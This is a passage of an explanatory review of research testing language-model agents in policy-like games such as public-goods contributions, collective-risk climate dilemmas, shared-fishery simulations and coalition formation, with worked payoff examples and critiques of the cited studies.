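# Language-model agents in governance and public-policy settings: what has been tested and what has not

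## What counts as testing strategic behaviour in a policy setting?

A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that learns from a large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, and so can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to act. It receives a description of a situation, chooses an action and receives the result. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as the model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts (the text it receives), processes its answers, tracks the current state of the situation and calls the model again for the next step.

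Researchers have placed LLM agents in games from economics and political science to see whether they behave strategically, which means choosing actions based on what other parties want and are likely to do. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work, and the games it describes are mostly small two-player puzzles, auctions, haggling, price-setting between firms, and parlour games of deception such as Werewolf. Little of this resembles government, where parties pay for public goods, manage shared resources, form coalitions, vote, regulate firms and negotiate with other states. In 2024, almost nobody had tested agents in those domains. As of late 2026, agents have been tested in public-goods games, bargaining over regulation remains almost untested, and coalition formation is somewhere in between. These judgements depend on what counts as a test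 and what counts as policy.

### Two towns and a river

Suppose two towns discharge sewage into the same river. Each can build a treatment plant for 6 million euros, and each plant brings each town a benefit of 4 million. If both build, each town gains 8 million and pays 6 million, which leaves 2 million. If only one builds, it gains 4 million and pays 6 million, while its neighbour gains 4 million and pays nothing.

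| | Town B builds | Town B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A builds** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| **Town A refuses** | A: 4, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Each number in the table is a payoff, which measures how good an outcome is for one player. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Refusing is town A's best response whether B builds (4 rather than 2) or refuses (0 rather than −2), and the same is true for B. When both refuse, neither town can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium. Both towns get 0 in this equilibrium, although each would get 2 if both built.

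With more than two players, this becomes the public-goods game from experimental economics. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a version in which three agents each decide, every round, whether to put 10 units into a common pool or keep them. The prompt contains the rules, worked examples of the payoffs and the full history of play.

When the decision is repeated, building can be a town's best response if its neighbour will build only as long as the town does, because refusing this year may bring a refusal next year. A known last round weakens this reasoning. Both towns refuse in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they refuse there too, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called backward induction.

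Now let LLM agents run the towns. In self-play a copy of the same model fills every seat. In a mixed group different models, or models and people, fill them. Take an agent that always builds. In self-play it earns 2 a round and looks like a fine cooperator. Beside a neighbour that always refuses it loses 2 a round, and it goes on building. Its behaviour is the same in both cases and is strategic in neither, but only the mixed group brings this out. (It should be said that "strategic" is no compliment. In a single round, the strategic town leaves the river dirty.)

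### From a dilemma to a policy

So far, the river example is a dilemma but hardly a policy problem. Suppose both towns belong to a river authority that can fine a town 3 million for having no plant. If its neighbour builds, a town now gets 2 from building and 1 from refusing. If its neighbour refuses, it gets −2 from building and −3 from refusing. Building is therefore the best response in both cases. Both towns benefit from voting for the fine, since it moves them from 0 to 2, and the strategic question is now which rule to live under rather than whether to pay for a plant. Suppose there is also a fishing village at the river's mouth, with no plant and no vote. The table does not include its losses, and the towns can strike a bargain that suits them both and ruins the village.

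In a policy setting, several parties with different interests decide on rules, public spending or shared resources. A procedure binds them to the result, which also affects people who took no part in the decision. A test does not meet these conditions just because its prompt calls an agent a "minister".

Some research uses the same vocabulary to study whether teams of agents can complete office tasks. Developers write rules for these teams under which one agent plans a report, another drafts it and a third has to approve it. The agents share a goal, and none of them gains when another loses. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) is close to this work. Its agents have preferences about which group to join, but they also have profiles of ability in mathematics, facts and logic, and they sort themselves much as workers join one project at a time. A governing coalition in a parliament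 differs because its members take ministries and budgets that the parties outside it wanted.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) belongs with the policy tests, although its title suggests a study of office life. Its agents compete for power within a group while playing a public-goods game with managers, elections and punishments that the experimenters can make more or less visible. The paper qualifies because this setup includes both conflicting interests and a binding procedure.

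### The model as subject and the model as stand-in

Researchers can use the same simulation to study how the model itself behaves, or to learn what mayors, voters or states would do, with the model standing in for them. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defines simulation in the second sense, as producing data that researchers can treat as if they had collected it from human participants. It lists the study of the models themselves as a separate, overlapping field.

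Evidence of how a model behaves is not evidence of how people would behave. If GPT-5 refuses to build the plant, that shows how GPT-5 responds to a certain prompt, and a human mayor might well have built it. There is evidence of this gap, but it is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite work in which models reproduced classic results of behavioural economics, while *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cites evidence that models consistently fail to reproduce how human behaviour is distributed in economic games. Both findings can be true, because a population of simulated mayors may get the average right and still lack the stubborn minority that decides a vote.

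If an agent with a persona (a description in the prompt of who it is and what it cares about) perfectly reproduced the voting record of real mayors, this would show that the model can produce a mayor's choices on request, but not how it would act with a budget of its own and no mayor to imitate.

A good match with past records does not guarantee much about new rules. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that plausible behaviour does not establish that a model decides the way people do, and that simulations resting on plausibility can fail under counterfactual conditions. This is the worst kind of failure for policy work, because researchers usually simulate a fine that nobody has yet imposed.

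The results of one experiment on conflict can be interpreted very differently under the two inquiries. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was to attack a passive opponent, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played 20 games in each of four conditions, for a total of 320. With two agents and an unknown number of periods, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. Adding a third agent raised the share to 81.3 per cent, while adding a channel for public messages lowered it to 42.5 per cent. When the agents knew that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack.

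These results are informative about the models. The agents' behaviour changed with the structure of the game, and the models differed widely. In the basic condition, all 20 of Sonnet's games stayed peaceful, while 52 of the other models' 60 games did not. The results would be close to useless as evidence about states, because the frequency of war would depend on which company's model was used. Chupilkin does not claim that they carry over to states, and proposes only using the agents to check whether the mechanisms of international-relations theory produce coherent behaviour. Even this use is open to objection, because a model may behave as the theory predicts only because its training data included textbooks on the theory. Gemini, when told that the game had ten periods, wrote in its private notes that it would use backward induction.

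### What public bodies use language models for

A model's own strategic behaviour would matter most if a government let it take part in negotiations, but so far governments use models mainly to read and to draft. In October 2025 the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* announced that its Consult tool had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini; one staffer said it had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, not yet published. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments (Stokel-Walker, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation.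 What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2026). Ireland is more cautious, and its departments mostly accept AI as an aid but forbid its use to generate official documents (The Irish Times, *Government departments are using AI, but one clear red line*, 2026). None of these systems acts for one party against another. The nearest case comes from Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's special envoy, who reportedly told the AI Journey 2026 conference that AI helps him make draft agreements reflect Moscow's position better. The source is UNIAN's *Спецпосланець РФ зізнався, що використовує ШІ під час підготовки до мирних переговорів*, a Ukrainian report that relays a Telegram channel, and even on that account a person puts the questions to the model while preparing for talks. Private companies have gone further and already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to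 Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

### What would refute the claim that a domain is untested

To test strategic behaviour, researchers must at least know what each party stood to gain. They can either set the payoffs themselves or record outcomes that can be checked afterwards, such as the size of the fine that passed or the number of fish left in the lake. Without this information, even a lifelike transcript of agents simulating a parliament cannot show whether a generous act was shrewd, mistaken or simply polite.

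The prompt in Chupilkin's game ranked the four outcomes but deliberately gave no numbers, on the ground that numbers bring in an arbitrary scale and may invite the models to do sums. The ranking is enough to make attacking the best response in the last period, but it may not be enough in earlier ones. If the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and payoffs add up over the periods, an agent that attacks a passive opponent in period nine gets 4 and the game ends. If both hold back in period nine and attack in period ten, each gets 3 and then 2, for a total of 5. Restraint in period nine is then a best response to restraint, so reasoning backward from the last period no longer forces an attack in the first. With other values it does. The attacks in all 80 of the ten-period games are therefore a striking regularity, but the ranking alone is not enough to show that they were correct play.

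A test also has to vary the conditions. An agent that builds a treatment plant when the fine is 3 million makes the best choice for its own payoff, but so does a program that always builds. If the fine is lowered to 1 million, refusing becomes the best response again (3 against 2 if the neighbour builds, −1 against −2 if the neighbour refuses). An agent that still builds at the lower fine was not responding to the payoffs. Researchers can also vary the partner, the number of players and the wording of the prompt for the same purpose.

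Finally, a test needs a standard to compare the behaviour with. This can be a computed best response, which is easiest to find against a scripted partner (a player that follows a fixed rule), or a human baseline, meaning results from people who played the same game under the same rules. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports its agents' contributions to a public good beside those of the human participants in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. A computed best response is enough when the model itself is the subject of study, though human results are an interesting addition. When the model stands in for people or institutions, the study needs a record of what those people or institutions did.

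Given these requirements, claims that a domain is untested look less sweeping than they sound. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* describes the analysis of coalition formation as "conspicuously absent from the literature", and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* describes competition for power within a group as absent from current multi-agent benchmarks. Researchers introducing a study that addresses a gap have some reason to describe that gap as wide, and each of these papers fills part of the gap it describes. A domain can also be absent from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing many models, and still have been tested in a single careful experiment. An experiment in which one model plays against copies of itself under one set of rules shows that the domain has been tested, but it supports few broader conclusions.

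## Do agents contribute to public goods when it pays, or by habit?

In the standard public-goods game, each of n players receives an endowment e, puts an amount c_i of it into a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Player i's payoff is

u_i = e − c_i + (r/n) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)

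Suppose there are four players with 20 tokens each, and r is 1.6. Each token in the pool then returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth keeps its 20 and gets 24 from the pool, for a total of 44, while the contributors get 24 each. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, whatever the others do, so in a single round the best response is always to contribute nothing.

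People rarely play this way. They tend to start by contributing about half their endowment, then cut back over the rounds without quite reaching zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared language models with 96 people in St. Gallen who had played this same game for ten rounds. The people cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round on average, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size. An agent that keeps contributing may do so to keep the others contributing, or it may put in a customary amount regardless of the payoffs.

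### Do reasoning models free-ride?

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* compared three of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, with four non-reasoning models. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Every round, each agent also chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members could not.

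In the earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 18.7 and the other three ordinary models between 13.7 and 14.9, and none of the four ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and contributed 5 or fewer 69 per cent of the time. Its stated reason was that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could impose sanctions, which is correct for a single round.

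The paper's subtitle, *Reasoning Language Models Become Free-Riders in Public Goods Games*, is broader than its results support. o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It never free-rode at medium effort, though almost 30 per cent of its contributions at high effort were 5 tokens or fewer. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort also come from single runs. The reasoning models differ from the ordinary ones in many other ways, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The safest conclusion is that some reasoning models of early 2025 free-rode heavily.

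Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Larger models settled at slightly lower contributions in later rounds, but size made no significant difference in the first round. First-round contributions depended most on instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text-completion model into one that follows requests. Tuned models contributed more than untuned ones in that round, which suggests that some of the cooperation comes from this training.

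### Punishment

Sanctions can make free-riding less profitable than contributing. In a group of seven with a multiplier of 1.6, each member earns 32 if everyone contributes fully, while a lone free-rider earns 47.4. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, each token spent on punishment removed three from its target. If each of the other six members spent one token, the free-rider would lose 18, which is more than the 15.4 it gained by not contributing.

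The agents seldom punished. Human participants punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and Llama-3.3-70B punished only about six times per hundred rewards. Its high contributions therefore did not depend on much actual punishment. Rewards may have made contributing profitable if they went mainly to the most generous members, but the averages do not show whether this happened.

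Teo tested punishment more directly by running the four-player game with and without it. In the human data, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. In the models, it lowered them at all six sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Models of three sizes punished players more if they had contributed more, while the largest model punished low contributors. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect. The software recorded replies it couldn't read as zero punishment, so the true amounts may be higher. Teo also considers the finding about who was punished to need replication.

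The two studies tested different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether sanctions help. Teo's agents had to play under the punishment rule, could not give rewards and ran on fairly small models from one family. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* chose whether to join the group with sanctions, so the models that joined may have been the ones that would have contributed anyway.

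### The last round and the price of generosity

A known last round removes the strategic reason for contributing. Even when the prompt announced the last round, Teo's largest model kept contributing its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. It did respond to other features of the game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end and an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round. When the prompt specified what the other players would contribute, the model gave about half a token more for each extra token from them, which is close to what people do.

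Teo explains this pattern with level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. A level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and each higher level responds to the level below it in the same way. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. People's choices are spread over several levels, but each size of Qwen mostly picked one or two numbers. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a fixed level for each type of game.

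The level-k account fits the guessing game better than the public-goods game. In a single round, every self-interested player at level 1 or above would contribute nothing, so an agent that matches the others' contributions is reciprocating rather than best-responding. The flat contributions are good evidence that these models contribute by habit, whether or not level-k theory explains the habit.

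*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* varied how much an agent loses by contributing in a three-player game. It used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, with prompts in English and Vietnamese and ten runs of each combination. An agent that contributes 10 units gets back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7, so it loses 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3. Keeping the units is therefore the best response in a single round at all three multipliers. Higher contributions at higher multipliers would show that agents respond to the size of the loss, but not that they are pursuing their own payoff. Across this game and a repeated two-player dilemma, the paper reports that cooperation changed with incentives, differed between languages and gave way to defection towards the end.

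### Groups of hundreds

Calling a model for every agent in every round is expensive, so in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words and turned them into computer programs, which then played 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. The prompts asked for either a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic", or a "Selfish" one. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game.

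The researchers ran every program against all possible histories of a short four-player game. In the public-goods game, the Collective strategies written by Claude and GPT contributed about two-thirds of the time, and those written by Gemini contributed 39 per cent. The Selfish strategies contributed between 8 and 14 per cent. The models could write both kinds of program, so how much the programs cooperated depended heavily on what the user had asked for.

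The study then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. When they played in groups of four, 40 per cent of users ended up with Collective strategies, and total payoffs were 65 per cent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, these figures fell to 11 per cent and 4 per cent. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, whose success leads others to copy them. Part of the difference may also be due to a lower return on contributions in larger groups. The multiplier was 2 for every group size, so each unit contributed returned 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

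| Study | Players | Rounds | Return to the contributor per unit | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | 7 | 15 | 0.23 if all are in one group | High in ordinary models, lower and uneven in reasoning models |
| Teo | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | Flat or rising |
| *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* | 3 | 10 | 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 | Moving towards defection near the end |
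| Willis and colleagues | 4 to 256 | 20 | 0.5 down to 0.01 | High or low according to the instruction |

The results conflict most clearly on the end of the game. Teo suspects that only models more capable than the Qwen family reason backward from a known last round, and cites a benchmark in which stronger models do defect there. The prompts could also explain some of the differences. *Corrupted by Reasoning* gave its agents no goal, and neither did Teo's neutral prompt, so free-riders and contributors may have assumed different goals. Teo's competitive prompt told agents to maximise their own earnings. It had no significant effect on average, but larger models made lower opening contributions under it and smaller models made higher ones.

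A more basic obstacle to telling habit from strategy in these games is that contributing is never the best response in a single round as long as the multiplier is smaller than the number of players. Researchers can reduce the loss from contributing, but an agent that cares only about its own payoff would still do better in that round by contributing nothing. A better test needs a game in which contributing raises the agent's own payoff in some situations but not in others.

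### When paying makes sense

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the collective-risk dilemma, a game Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study climate protection. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees the others' contributions. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery destroys everyone's savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units each, or 2 a round.

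If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. That average is less than 20 when p is greater than 1/2, so paying is then better for the group. At p = 0.1, players who pay nothing keep 36 on average, so the target is not worth reaching, but at p = 0.9 they keep 4 on average and it is.

A single player's best choice depends on what the others pay. If the other five pay nothing, a player can add at most 40 to the pool and cannot save the group, so its best response is to pay nothing as well. Universal refusal is therefore a Nash equilibrium at every risk below certainty. Now suppose the pool will reach exactly 120 if the player pays x. It keeps 40 − x if it pays, and expects 40(1 − p) if it pays nothing and the group fails, so paying is worthwhile as long as x is no more than 40p. At p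 = 0.9 a player would pay up to 36, so equal shares of 20 are an equilibrium. At p = 0.1 it would pay at most 4, and six payments of 4 come to only 24. A sensible agent may therefore refuse to pay even at high risk if it expects the others to refuse.

This excuse is unnecessary in two situations, because paying lowers an agent's own payoff whatever the others do. The first is a game with no risk (p = 0). The second is when the outcome is already settled, because the pool has reached 120 or no longer can. An agent that pays in either situation wastes its money, however cautious or public-spirited it is.

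The study ran 3,950 games with five models, ten games for each condition. In 550 of them, copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk. In another 1,000, a model played with scripted partners, and 1,500 mixed two models. The remaining 900 repeated the self-play games with changed prompts or settings, or with added questions.

### Contributions at zero risk

Each figure in the table is the average amount, out of 40, that an agent paid over ten rounds of self-play. The original prompt did not state a goal. The version on the right added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered and dropped wording such as "climate account" and "disaster".

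| | No goal, p = 0 | No goal, p = 0.1 | No goal, p = 0.9 | Own payoff, p = 0 | Own payoff, p = 0.1 | Own payoff, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
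| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the original prompt, four of the five models paid heavily even when the risk of disaster was zero. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk but its full share at a risk of 10 per cent. Huynh and colleagues note that in the original experiment with people, half the groups succeeded when the risk was 90 per cent and none did when it was 10 per cent, so people evidently responded to the size of the risk.

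An agent that strongly dislikes risk might pay its full share at p = 0.1 because it prefers a certain 20 to a 90 per cent chance of 40. But risk aversion cannot explain paying at p = 0, where the agent is certain to keep 20 if it pays and 40 if it doesn't.

The averages also hide two odd failures. Qwen agents contributed 2 units each round until the last, when they usually contributed nothing. Their groups typically stopped at 108 units, short of the target of 120, which they reached in only 2 of 110 games. Grok's groups reached the target in every game, on average before the end of round seven, but each agent then contributed another 13 units with no added benefit.

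The original prompt told the agents that the group "must" reach its target, which they could reasonably have taken as an instruction. But neutral wording alone changed little, and 245 of 300 agents still contributed something at zero risk. When the prompt also stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, 132 contributed, and apart from the 60 Grok agents, most of those gave very little. Much of the waste therefore came from the lack of a clear goal. The study tried only one phrasing of one goal. A useful further test would tell agents to maximise the group's payoff, because the right contribution at zero risk would still be nothing. If the waste disappeared there too, the improvement would come from stating a clear goal rather than from making that goal selfish.

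Stating the goal did not lead most models to adjust their contributions to the risk, however. Claude and Gemini still contributed a full share at p = 0.1. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk, so it came closest to contributing according to the expected payoff.

### Correct answers that did not change play

Huynh and colleagues checked whether the models could do the arithmetic. They interrupted 150 games played with the original prompt and asked one agent whether it would get more on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. They sent the questions in separate calls, so the answers never entered the game.

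Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. In the first half of the games at p = 0.1, these three models answered 97 per cent of the time that paying nothing was worth more. Yet the agents that gave these answers paid 20.1 units at p = 0.1 and 20.3 at p = 0.9. Qwen answered at every risk level that paying nothing was better, which is wrong at p = 0.9, but it also kept paying.

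The agents' answers differ strikingly from their play, but the question is much easier than the game. An agent answering the question only has to compare two complete outcomes it has been given, while an agent choosing its next payment has to think of making that comparison itself. A very cautious agent could also answer correctly and still prefer the certain 20.

### Partners that follow a script

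Scripted partners allow a more exact test, because researchers can compute the best response by trying all 59,049 possible sequences of ten payments. An agent should pay nothing beside five partners that always pay nothing, because it cannot reach the target alone, and nothing beside five that always pay 4 units, because they reach the target without its help. Five partners that always pay 2 units will put 100 in the pool, so the agent should pay nothing when p is below 1/2 and a total of 20 when p is above it.

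No model reliably found these responses. The models played 186 of the 1,000 scripted games exactly right, and in all 186 the right total was the usual 20 units. This measure is strict because the agents did not know that their partners followed a script, and they might reasonably have contributed in the early rounds to see what the others would do. Contributions made after the outcome was settled are harder to justify. With partners that contributed nothing, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing once the target was out of reach, while Qwen wasted another 12 units and Grok another 11. Some of the contributions made after a group had met its target may be addition errors, since the prompt listed past contributions but not their sum.

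The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is therefore a little too strong, because the models did adapt to their partners, though barely to the risk. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while risk accounted for almost none. For an agent that always gave the best response, risk would have accounted for half.

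### Mixed groups and selection by payoff

Contributing exactly an equal share is a fragile habit because it leaves no margin for a partner that contributes less. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six Gemini agents, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, and the others usually failed because Qwen contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could still reach the target with a Qwen agent because they contributed more than they had to. Some models also took advantage of generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 10 units when grouped with five Grok agents, half its usual share.

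Keeping the agents that earned the most in their group would favor those that pay less, because all players in a group share the same pool and the same lottery. Suppose a group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent misses the target at p = 0.9. Each Gemini agent has 20 units left, worth 2 on average after the lottery, and the Qwen agent has 22, worth 2.2. Qwen is ahead of its partners, even though all six would have had far more if it had paid 2 more units.

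Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy the model used by an agent with a higher payoff. When the whole population was a single group of six, this process favoured Qwen, and at p = 0.9 groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when every model was equally common. When the population was 30 and groups of six formed at random, the process favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because some Gemini agents played in groups without Qwen and kept their 20 units. This result disappeared when payoffs had only a weak effect on imitation, and it also depended on which models were available to copy.

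This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding that larger numbers made selection more harmful, because the two studies enlarged different things. Willis and colleagues enlarged the group that shares one pool, which is like adding signatories to a treaty. Huynh and colleagues kept the group at six and enlarged the population around it, which is like adding more treaties.

Cooperation in self-play shows that copies of one model, given the same prompt, can reach a good outcome together. This may be enough for an organisation that runs all the agents itself. At p = 0.9, Gemini's copies reached the target in every game and wasted nothing. A program that contributes 2 units every round would have done the same, and only the games at lower risk showed that Gemini's contributions did not depend on the risk. Self-play also could not show how easily one different partner would undo the result.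 This matters in public policy because towns, ministries and states are likely to choose their own agents.

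## Can agents manage a shared resource and write their own rules?

Economists call a fish stock a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is lost to the rest. A cleaner river is different because one town can enjoy it without leaving less for its neighbour. Many common-pool resources also regrow at a rate that depends on how much is left. In a repeated public-goods game, players get a new endowment every round however little they contributed in the last one, but a village that empties its lake has nothing to catch next year. Villages that avoid this usually have rules about who may fish and how much, and the newer tests let the agents write such rules themselves.

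### One month on the lake

The standard test is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the program carries out all five catches at once. It then announces what each agent took, and the agents discuss the situation in ordinary language. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The game lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons and the fishery collapses.

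The sustainable harvest is the largest total catch x that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's stock h:

2(h − x) ≥ h, so x ≤ h/2

A full lake therefore supports a total catch of 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Even a small excess depletes it quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the third harvest empties the lake. A sustainable catch can also be lower than necessary. With 60 tons in the lake, five agents could take 6 tons each indefinitely, but if they took only 2 each for one month, the lake would refill and they could take 10 each from then on.

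An agent has an incentive to overfish because the others share the resulting loss. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 15. Next month's stock is 90 tons, and the group must catch 10 tons less than usual to refill the lake. If all five share that cut equally, the overfisher has gained 5 tons and given up 2. A sole owner would have given up all 10. Restraint therefore benefits a selfish agent only if its overfishing would lead the others to fish more later, or if a rule penalizes it. Yet all five do better over the whole game if everyone holds back, since catching 10 tons a month gives each agent 120 tons, while emptying the lake in the first month gives each 20.

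GovSim scores groups against the sustainable harvest but doesn't calculate how much an individual agent should take to serve its own interests, given what the others take. Its scores can therefore reveal overfishing, but not whether an agent overfished out of calculated self-interest or confusion. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies a shared energy supply, uses two standards: what a single planner would take, and what users would take if nobody cooperated.

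### Which groups kept their lake

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, each in groups of five copies of the same model. They ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o's groups did best, lasting all twelve months in 53.3 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo at 40 per cent. Groups of most other models never lasted the year, and many used up the resource in the first month. The groups that failed that early had no chance to agree on a limit, because the agents cannot talk until after the first harvest.

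Conversation helped agents running the four best models conserve the resource in GovSim. Without it, they overused the resource by 22 per cent. The agents cannot enforce promises, so talking does not change their payoffs, but it lets them agree on how much to take. Models asked to choose a catch in isolation picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They call this universalisation, after the moral test that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. It lengthened survival by four months on average. However, the sentence also gave the sustainable amount, so it may have helped because agents no longer had to calculate that amount themselves. A later version of GovSim in *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the hint and the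 discussion, so agents must judge a safe catch from the stock and past harvests.

The 53.3 per cent figure is now mostly of historical interest. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario three times per model, and groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 survived every run. This does not mean that GPT-4o had improved, because the models also did better in the fishery than in the other two scenarios in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 caught 99.5 per cent of the sustainable total, while GPT-4o caught only 59 per cent. The smaller models still depleted the lake within two months, although GPT-4o-mini lasted twelve months instead of one when given the universalisation sentence.

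Agents in mixed groups behaved less rigidly than those in the collective-risk games. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and all of these groups survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one group in three survived, and with three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month. Persuasion works only if fish remain after the first harvest. It also has limits when the newcomer has a different goal. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, Piatti and colleagues added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit, and the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

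Some of these results depend heavily on wording. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up and the agents bear the burden of removing it. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, yet most of the models that had overfished the lake until it collapsed kept the house habitable. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added only a description of how the agents regarded one another. In groups of three, agents with wholly positive relations did reliably better than agents with wholly negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with groups whose prompts did not mention relations, the gains depended on the model. Adding a rule to GovSim also adds words to the prompt, and those words may affect the results separately from the rule.

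### Rules that the agents write

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents managing a shared fishery elect a leader. This is a mild kind of institution because the leader guides the discussion but each agent still decides its own catch. The election therefore doesn't change how much an agent gains by overfishing.

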